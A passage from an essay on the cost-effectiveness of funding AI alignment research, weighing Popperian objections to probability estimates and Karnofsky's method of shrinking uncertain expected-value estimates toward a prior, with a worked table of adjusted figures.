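The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and we can't know today what we will only learn tomorrow. The physicist David Deutsch has made a similar argument. If they are right, P in the formula for expected value doesn't stand for anything, since a solution to alignment would be new knowledge. Someone living in 1200, for example, couldn't have given the internet even a low probability, because they couldn't have conceived of it.

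Masrani (2020), in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, used this argument against a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They estimate that giving $10,000 to AI safety does as much good as saving 100,000 lives, assuming a quadrillion people are still to come. This implies that the gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of securing all those future lives. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, the 7 in a million from the log-uniform prior comes to about 0.36 in a million per $10,000, or 3,600 times as much. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but such a large gap makes it easier to see why Masrani considers these calculations meaningless.

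Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, shared Masrani's worry about utopian thinking but thought the objection to expected utility was mistaken. MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, replied that people often do better than chance at predicting things they don't fully understand. You can often guess what a friend will do without knowing everything the friend knows. These models estimate only how long the missing ideas might take, not what they are.

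Mathematics provides evidence for both sides. For decades, an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, and people could use that figure without knowing the proofs. Then AI systems settled about a third of the most-discussed problems in six months. Popper's argument, which Masrani sets out in full in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, would lead one to expect such a surge, because it was caused by new knowledge about how to make discoveries. Forecasts based on past rates seem to work as long as people keep making discoveries in the same way. Alignment research is changing fast, so there is little reason to trust old rates there.

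Another reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. If a funder values a solution to alignment at $100 billion and refuses to pay $200,000 for another researcher-year only because success is too unlikely, they are acting as if that year would raise the chance of success by less than 2 in a million.

A follower of Popper can answer that people can choose between policies by criticising the arguments for them, without any numbers, and that a probability inferred from somebody's choice is not evidence about the world. Both points seem right. Implied odds can show that a funder pays for a small chance in one place and refuses a better one elsewhere, but not which decision was the mistake. The Popperian argument gives a good reason to treat 7 in a million as a way of stating assumptions, not as a measurement, but it doesn't show that probabilities for discoveries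 are meaningless.

### Shrinking a shaky estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, is happy to use probabilities but thinks most people leave out the prior probability. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. A website that ranks beers applies similar reasoning by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

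Karnofsky wants donors to treat estimates of a project's impact the same way, starting from a prior based on how much good such projects usually do and moving towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. If the prior and the error in the estimate are both normally distributed, the adjusted figure is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out this formula for him.

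After several corrections, the log-uniform prior gave 5,800 lives saved per researcher-year, assuming that failure would kill everybody. Suppose a good charity would typically save 40 lives with the same money. Values like these can differ by factors of ten, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. In the table, a spread of "a factor of 10" means one standard deviation multiplies or divides the figure by 10.

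| Spread of the prior around 40 lives | Likely error in the estimate of 5,800 | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 3 | 480 | 670 |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | 110 | 180 |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Factor of 30 | Factor of 10 | 1,250 | 7,900 |

If good projects rarely differ by much more than a factor of 3, and the alignment estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10, the expected number of lives saved drops from 5,800 to 180. A funder should then prefer a well-tested programme that reliably saves 200 for the same money. Many people cut such estimates by half or three quarters to be safe, but that would still leave at least 1,450 lives saved.

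The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. If some projects are thousands of times better than others, the median still falls, but the mean rises above the original estimate because there is a real chance that alignment research is one of the exceptional projects. Karnofsky admits that it is hard to say which projects the prior should describe. Health charities are a poor guide to work that might affect everyone alive, and a prior based on attempts to save the world would have to include a great many failures.

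He also applies the formula to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. In his version, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim of X has an error as large as X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), so larger claims get less weight. A claim of 10 is worth 0.1 and a claim of 100 only 0.01. Critics replied that the prior already makes huge values unlikely, so increasing the error as well counts the same suspicion twice. If the error stays at 10, a claim of 100 is worth 0.99, ten times as much as a claim of 10.

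The formula also treats the estimate as a single number, although some parts of it are much more certain than others. The world's population is known to be about eight billion. Most of the guesswork is in the chance that one researcher makes the difference and the chance that failure would kill everyone, so it would be better to shrink those two separately, each towards its own prior. The broad priors tried earlier gave between 4 and 12 in a million for the researcher's chance, and well-informed people's estimates of the risk from failure differ by a factor of ten.

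GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that even a properly adjusted probability isn't enough, because people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it. Hesitating makes sense if a funder can use the time to learn something. Karnofsky complains that explicit expected values give donors no reason to pay for sceptical inquiry, but the funder who could find out whether a conjecture was easy or hard had reason to spend up to 16 per cent of the budget on the answer. With a deadline, however, a funder who waits for firm evidence about alignment may get it too late to use it.
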